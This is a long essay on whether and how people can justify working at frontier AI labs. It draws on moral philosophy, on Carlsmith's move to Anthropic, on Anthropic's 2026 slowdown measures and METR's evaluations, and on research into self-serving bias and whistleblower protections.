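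A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and doubted even more that it was obviously right. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates his two objections. The first is that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the keener man would do as for what he does himself. The second is that it leaves no room for integrity, which for Williams meant, roughly, acting from the commitments that make a person who he is. If George has to drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone else's plans mean that sticking to it would have worse results, it is hard to say that he was ever committed to it.

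Williams argued that George's discomfort expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and that he can't treat it as just an unpleasant sensation to weigh against the salary unless he has already given up that judgement. He was responding to the obvious objection that George is being squeamish and putting his own feelings ahead of other people's lives.

Williams did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 villagers, and their captain offers to let 19 go if Jim, a passing traveller, will kill one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

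The older chemist's argument applies better to George than to someone who trains models. George would do good in the job by being less keen than the man who would otherwise take it, but a researcher who deliberately worked slowly would probably lose her job.

Many lab researchers also differ from George in that they want superintelligence built, only more carefully. For them, integrity may require joining a careful lab. Williams's example should instead trouble researchers who work on superintelligence while believing that nobody should be building it yet. Most of them could find another good job far more easily than George could.

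### Right and still guilty

A researcher might decide that staying is the right choice and still feel that she is doing something wrong. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, argued that the right choice can still be a moral wrong. He imagined a politician who has always condemned torture but orders his men to torture a captured rebel, who probably knows where his comrades have hidden bombs due to explode in apartment buildings within a day. Walzer thought that this might be the right decision, but that the politician would still be guilty of a moral crime and, if he were a good man, would know it.

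Lepora and Goodin take a similar view of aid workers who supply a warlord because people would otherwise starve. The workers may be choosing the lesser evil, but they should acknowledge that it is an evil and not claim that good intentions make them innocent.

On this view, a researcher who is right to stay may still owe the public something. She could be candid about the risk, support laws that would restrain her employer, or give away much of what she earns from her shares.

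The comparison is too favourable to the researcher in one respect, because Walzer's politician acts in the name of people who elected him and nobody elected the staff of an AI company. Walzer also thought that ordinary people probably have a right to avoid posts in which they might have to do terrible things, so a researcher who turns down the job isn't shirking a duty. Another risk is that guilt becomes a comfort. The politician gives one terrible order in an emergency, whereas a researcher who has felt bad about her work for six years without changing anything may be treating her guilt as if it made up for the work.

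### Should people shun lab staff?

In 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller urged people who fear AI to condemn those who build it, personally and in public. He argued that people attach moral judgements to other people and find it hard to get angry at a competitive dynamic. If someone says an industry may kill her children but stays friendly with the people who work in it, the public will conclude she doesn't mean it. Miller thought a decade of polite persuasion had failed. He would welcome back anyone who left the industry and told the public what they had seen.

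Some who agreed with him that the work is evil did not want to call the workers evil, because people tend to stop listening when they hear that about themselves. An alignment researcher at OpenAI seemed to confirm this when he said that he doubted stigma would work, and that comparisons with the Nazis did not make him want to talk to the people making them.

Another difficulty is that stigma mostly deters people who care about being good. Suppose a lab has 100 suitable candidates for 50 jobs, 40 of whom are worried about AI, and stigma puts off 30 of the worried ones. The lab can still fill every job, but the share of candidates who are worried falls from two in five to one in seven. Stigma would slow the lab only if it put off more people than the lab could replace. Even if lab staff deserve blame, as Miller argues, blaming them may not achieve what Miller expects.

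### Does safety work at the labs do more harm than good?

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues against the employees who seem easiest to defend, the safety researchers. He thinks they cannot catch up while their colleagues keep scaling the models. In his view, their methods also help turn models into products, and their findings about dangerous abilities can give other researchers ideas. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety researchers to other work. Their presence also makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealists and win over politicians.

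A good example supports his point about products. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make AI do what people want. OpenAI used it to turn a rather erratic text predictor into ChatGPT.

Ellen's claim that safety research can't catch up is harder to assess. If he is right, safety staff achieve little at a lab but would achieve little elsewhere too, and the only remedy would be to stop scaling. Safety staff do lend their employers credibility, as he says, but some of the most damaging statements about Anthropic have come from its own alignment researchers, and the press paid attention partly because of where they worked.

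80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at AI labs, told Ellen that it disagreed and thought working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. Another critic thought that worried people should probably take capabilities jobs. He argued that if they stay away, the labs will hire less worried people, and that concern spreads when colleagues hear it every day. He added that managers can dismiss a safety researcher's fears as part of her job, but take more notice of a frightened engineer.

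That last step is the weakest in the case for joining. A capabilities researcher makes the model more powerful every day, while the benefit is that she might one day persuade a colleague or raise an alarm. When Ellen asked why no whistleblower had come forward, the critic answered that there was nothing to report yet. Staff have since spoken out several times, so the hope had some basis, but usually after years of work for the labs.

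### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained why and conceded nearly everything a critic of the company could want.

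He thinks there is a double-digit chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important role in that. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. In his view, nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and the best plan he knows of is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem. He doesn't think cures and growth justify the danger, and the only kind of excuse he accepts for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway.

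Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thinks it probably does more good than harm. It can study dangerous behaviour in frontier models, set better norms for the industry and argue for regulation, and he feels worse when he imagines the world without it. He thinks joining could be justified even if Anthropic did more harm than good, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. He says he will leave if he decides joining was a mistake, or if he can't write as freely as he wants to.

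One commenter wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". That is a little unfair, because someone can oppose a race and still think that one of the runners needs help. The same commenter made a better objection, that Carlsmith passed over the option of working against the race, for instance by advocating for an international treaty. Carlsmith says he has weighed other work he could do, but he keeps private that part of his reasoning, which may be the most important part.

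His argument for working at a harmful institution also relies on his intuition that people he knows, such as Evan Hubinger, are doing the right thing. People's intuitions about their friends are poor evidence. His comparison of the world with and without Anthropic is hard to make because, as he points out, one has to imagine what all its staff would otherwise be doing.

Carlsmith was wary of hoping that Anthropic would do the right thing at great commercial cost. Three months later, the company gave up its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, which suggests his wariness was justified.

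In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers also asked Carlsmith about money. He said he would accept shares for now, although they could bias him, because he wanted to be able to give money away and also valued the freedom and security for himself. Another reader asked why he hadn't signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. He said he was still working out how much public support a safe technology ought to need. This is Häggström's problem about consent, which Carlsmith had not resolved when he took the job.

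### How much depends on the size of the risk?

If building superintelligence had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be eight deaths, fewer than many ordinary products cause. Häggström's argument would then have little force, and there would be no great wrong to be complicit in. At 10%, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths. His conclusion is much the same at 2% or 50%, so disputes over whether the risk is 5% or 25% have little bearing on it.

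The dispute over safety staff depends less on the size of the risk than one might expect. Suppose they cut the risk by a tenth but raise it by a twentieth by helping the company go faster. They then do more good than harm whatever the initial risk, because the cut is larger than the increase. A 20% risk falls to 19%, and a 1% risk falls to 0.95%. The initial risk matters again if going faster adds a fixed amount. Adding half a percentage point would be worth accepting to remove a tenth of a 20% risk, which is two points, but not to remove a tenth of a 1% risk, which is only a tenth of a point.

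Some conclusions don't depend on the level of risk. An employee who hides a failed safety test wrongs the people who rely on it, however small she thinks the danger is. George's objection to chemical weapons didn't rest on a forecast of how many people they would kill. Kutz's test of who has joined a project also gives the same result at any level of risk, although joining is open to blame only if the danger is real.

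Two people at neighbouring desks can therefore be in different moral positions. An engineer who sincerely puts the risk at one in a billion is not knowingly risking anyone's life, though Lepora and Goodin would ask how hard she had tried to find out. A colleague who puts it at 10% doesn't have that excuse, even if the engineer turns out to be right.

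## How can a good reason be told from a rationalisation?

An engineer who thinks the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion can keep an interesting, well-paid job with a clear conscience. Her belief is convenient, but it may also be true. A critic who points out her motive has explained why she might believe it even if it were false, but he still has to show that it is false.

The motive does make her word weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's claim to be careful is true. If the company's spokesman would make the claim 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the outsider's estimate to about 82%. If he would make the claim whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 50%. People who dismiss a claim because of who is making it often behave as if their estimate should fall to zero.

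Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that the motives behind a particular person's actions are "hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. That works for policies, but a researcher deciding whether to trust her own reasons needs a way to examine them, and a public that has to rely on a company's word needs a way to examine the company's reasons.

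### What to look for

People with a good reason can usually say in advance what would make it lapse. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because of the German bomb, so he knew to leave when he learned that there wouldn't be one. Joe Carlsmith said he would leave Anthropic if he decided that joining was a mistake, or if he could not write as freely as he wanted. Outsiders can't observe the first condition, but they might notice the second if he stopped publishing.

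Researchers' beliefs should also change when the evidence goes against them. Suppose an engineer says her lab would never release a model that had failed a safety test, and then it does. She ought to think less of the lab. If she concludes instead that the test can't have been important, she may be right, but she should ask whether she thought so before the release.

A reason usually commits people to some sacrifices. Someone who says she works at a lab to make it safer should be willing to report a failed test even if it loses her a promotion. If she reports it and loses the promotion, she is probably sincere, though she could still be mistaken.

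It also helps to imagine a rival giving the same reason. If "we must stay at the frontier because the others are less careful" excuses Anthropic, it excuses every company whose staff believe it. Anyone who accepts it only from her own employer needs a fact that sets that employer apart, preferably one the rival's staff would admit.

Finally, an outsider should be able to check the facts the reason depends on. None of these tests is decisive. If people with good reasons passed a test 80% of the time and people who were rationalising passed it 40% of the time, a pass would raise the odds that a reason is good from even to two to one. Companies can also learn what their critics look for and arrange to pass the tests.

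### Anthropic's measures of autumn 2026

Anthropic is a useful case because it took several measures within three months and explained them in writing. In September Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as staff. He announced the other measures in his November essay, and Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time two of them would gain.

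| Measure | Terms | Estimated delay to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A team from METR has employee-like access | None intended |
| Later training | Pretraining of the next model starts in January, at least six weeks late | 2–3 days |
| Waiting period | As an experiment, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | About two to four weeks, if Anthropic keeps it up |
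| Hold on releases | No general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve | No estimate |

The two-week figure is for the full automation of AI research, and the four-week figure is for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. All these numbers come from a model of how AI research will speed up, so they are rough.

### Would Anthropic stop?

Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a stopping condition of a sort, but it doesn't specify what observation would change that belief. A company could have repeated bad incidents and still truthfully say that its belief had not changed. The training delay has a smaller version of this flaw, because Anthropic judges its own progress. According to the Associated Press, Amodei said the delay would last longer if the company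 was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

Anthropic does have written thresholds, and METR, an outside evaluator, has reviewed one of them. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

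*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

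The public sentence was defensible, but readers would have assumed a wider margin. On a harsh reading, Anthropic decided for itself whether it had reached a line and gave itself the benefit of the doubt. On a kinder reading, companies set early warnings well short of the danger, so a close call in July mattered little. METR agreed that the risk was low, which supports the kinder reading, but the public did not learn how close the call was until November.

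Amodei does better on changing his mind. He rejected a pause in 2023, and in September 2026 he named two developments that had persuaded him to slow down. But he has continued to hold that Anthropic should keep building at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei holds that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. His need for the belief is a reason to examine it closely, but doesn't show that it is false. Amodei could make his position easier to test by saying what result, by what date, would convince him that alignment was not going to work in time.

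### What did the measures cost?

Anthropic has given something up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment. Amodei also presented the six-week training delay as a significant concession.

Lifland's estimate of two or three days makes the training delay look like a much smaller sacrifice, and it may have been smaller still. A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle on a fake delay. Evaluators could settle the question by comparing Anthropic's training schedule from before it decided on the delay with how it used its chips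 afterwards.

The 14-day wait got fewer headlines than the training delay, but on Lifland's numbers its effect would be roughly five to ten times as large. To have that effect, it would have to last throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Dave Karpf complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share listing. The listing went ahead on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei published his essay, and raised $81 billion. The Associated Press reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors plainly did not regard the delay as a serious loss.

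It is less clear that Amodei's reasons required him to postpone the listing. Postponing it would not have made any model safer unless new shareholders push the company to go faster. They may well do that, and Karpf's criticism depends on it. A better test will come when Anthropic has to choose between a deadline that shareholders care about and a safeguard that isn't ready. The hold on releases could force that choice soon, because every month without a new model gives customers a reason to switch to a competitor.

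### Would Anthropic accept the same argument from OpenAI?

In one important respect, Amodei passes this test. The law he proposes would bind his own company too, and it would let the government block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their sale. He also wants other companies to slow down as Anthropic has (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). But he suggests that the law impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. That is consistent with his view that a company can do only so much alone, but it means Anthropic does not yet follow the rule it recommends.

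The argument for staying in the race does worse. One of Anthropic's defenders on LessWrong supposed that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and 60% if anyone else does. On those figures, Anthropic would lower the chance of things going right by stopping alone. But someone at OpenAI could make the same argument with the names swapped. To prefer Anthropic's version, an outsider would need evidence for the 20-point difference that did not come from people who work at Anthropic or admire it.

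### How much can the evaluators check?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own the company's shares or depend on it for money. METR takes no payment from AI companies. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and published the estimate two weeks before the listing.

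That finding was awkward for a chief executive who was calling for a slowdown, but it may have pleased investors. METR's view that the July models might have crossed a threshold is better evidence of independence, because it is hard to see how Anthropic gained from it.

The public cannot check the reasoning behind either finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, especially for a company that wants the field to slow down, but it would also be a good excuse for hiding something embarrassing. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know where they are relying on trust.

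Gyges (2026) answers no to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. Unlike a bank, which cannot turn away its regulator, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

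Gyges wrote in mid-September, before METR published its reports. The reports are evidence against his suspicion that evaluators would go easy on their friends, but not against his point about power. METR could tell the public that a threshold might have been crossed, but it could not make Anthropic act.

For comparison, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Anyone who objects to these restrictions should object equally to Anthropic's redactions.

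Apollo's case also shows that a motive for making an argument doesn't settle whether the argument is right. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it stood to gain if people agreed. But it was still right that nobody can catch a problem in July by testing the finished model in September.

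Overall, the measures fit the claim that Anthropic is trying to build AI more carefully than it has to. They give very little evidence of whether it would stop if careful building turned out not to be enough, because nothing it did that autumn required it to make that choice.

### Critics and leavers have motives too

Ng thinks some people have incentives to sound alarmed, because warnings attract attention, impress investors, can lead to regulations that burden competitors, and let companies or politicians present themselves as saviours. He says he has seen people begin with mild statements, get praise for them, and become more alarmist over time, partly because they felt bound to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This is also gradual accommodation, but towards fear. Ng offers his own observations and no figures. He also acknowledges an interest of his own, since he strongly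 favours open-source AI, which strict safety rules could restrict.

People who resign have often made real sacrifices, as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon did, so their sincerity is hard to doubt. But the sacrifice also gives them a reason to go on believing in the danger, since someone who has given up a fortune would not want to learn that it was unnecessary. It is fair to ask them what evidence would convince them that they were wrong to leave. If they attribute every safe year to luck, no number of safe years could change their minds. They might be right about the luck, as the engineers who worried about the space shuttle's O-rings were, but they should be able to point to evidence comparable to the burnt rings found after earlier flights.

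Within two days of the September essay, Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on artificial general intelligence himself, interpreted Amodei's motives in terms of "civilized self-deception" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). Nobody could have known by then whether Anthropic would do what Amodei said. Anthropic let the evaluators in a month later and delayed its training run in the autumn, so "precalculatedly abortive" now looks premature, though a harsher critic could still call the slowdown tiny.

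Lifland is an example of a critic who does better. He disagrees with Amodei about whether to pause, but he commended him for publishing his views, put numbers on the measures, and rated the little-noticed waiting period above the one that made the news. A reader can dispute Lifland's model without judging anyone's character.

### What helps people check their own reasons?

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested a remedy in their 1997 experiment with the Texas lawsuit. They told some participants about self-serving bias and then had them list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award fell from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. An earlier attempt, in which people wrote the most convincing essay they could for the other side, did not help.

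In 1984, Charles Lord and two colleagues asked people to evaluate studies of the death penalty. People were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Simply telling them to be fair made little difference. The question they asked themselves is close to imagining a rival making one's own argument, so the rival test has some experimental support.

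The evidence is moderate at best. The lawsuit experiment was small, and when other researchers repeated the original bargaining study, they found much less bias to remove. No one seems to have tried the exercise with lab staff. It would take little effort, though a team that lists the weaknesses of its safety plan before every release could come to treat the list as a formality.

A researcher can also write down personal red lines, events that would make her resign or speak out. "If the company becomes irresponsible, I'll leave" is nearly useless, because by the time she has to judge whether it has, she will have worked there for several more years. "If managers release a model over the safety team's written objection, I'll resign within a month" is much harder to explain away. She can give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI and ask him to bring it up every year.

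The evidence that red lines work is indirect. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of "if-then" plans and found that people who made them were considerably more likely to reach their goals. But the goals were mostly things people already wanted to do, like exercising or taking medicine, and giving up a career is much harder. Anthropic's old promise to pause also shows that whoever sets a red line can change it later. A red line may also make everything short of it feel acceptable.

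Checklists for AI researchers go a little further. They include questions about whether a researcher has told anyone about her red lines, and whether she recognises in herself the excuses that Bandura described. No published study appears to show that these checklists change behaviour. Some are worded as if working at a lab were obviously wrong, which will mostly annoy the people they are for. It would be better to ask a researcher what she expected of her lab when she joined, and whether it has happened.

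Recognising a bad reason does little good if a researcher is too afraid to act on that knowledge. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for handling safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

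Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower protections have extended to breaches of its AI Act. Unlike California's law, they can cover public disclosure if official reports get no proper response or the danger is imminent. But they apply only to breaches of the law, and building a frightening model may not be one. In the United States, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry.

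Research on corporate fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers may matter less than paying them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government often pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said they had been fired, pushed out or given a different job. None of the laws described here offers AI researchers a reward, and even a large one might be small compared with the value of their company shares.
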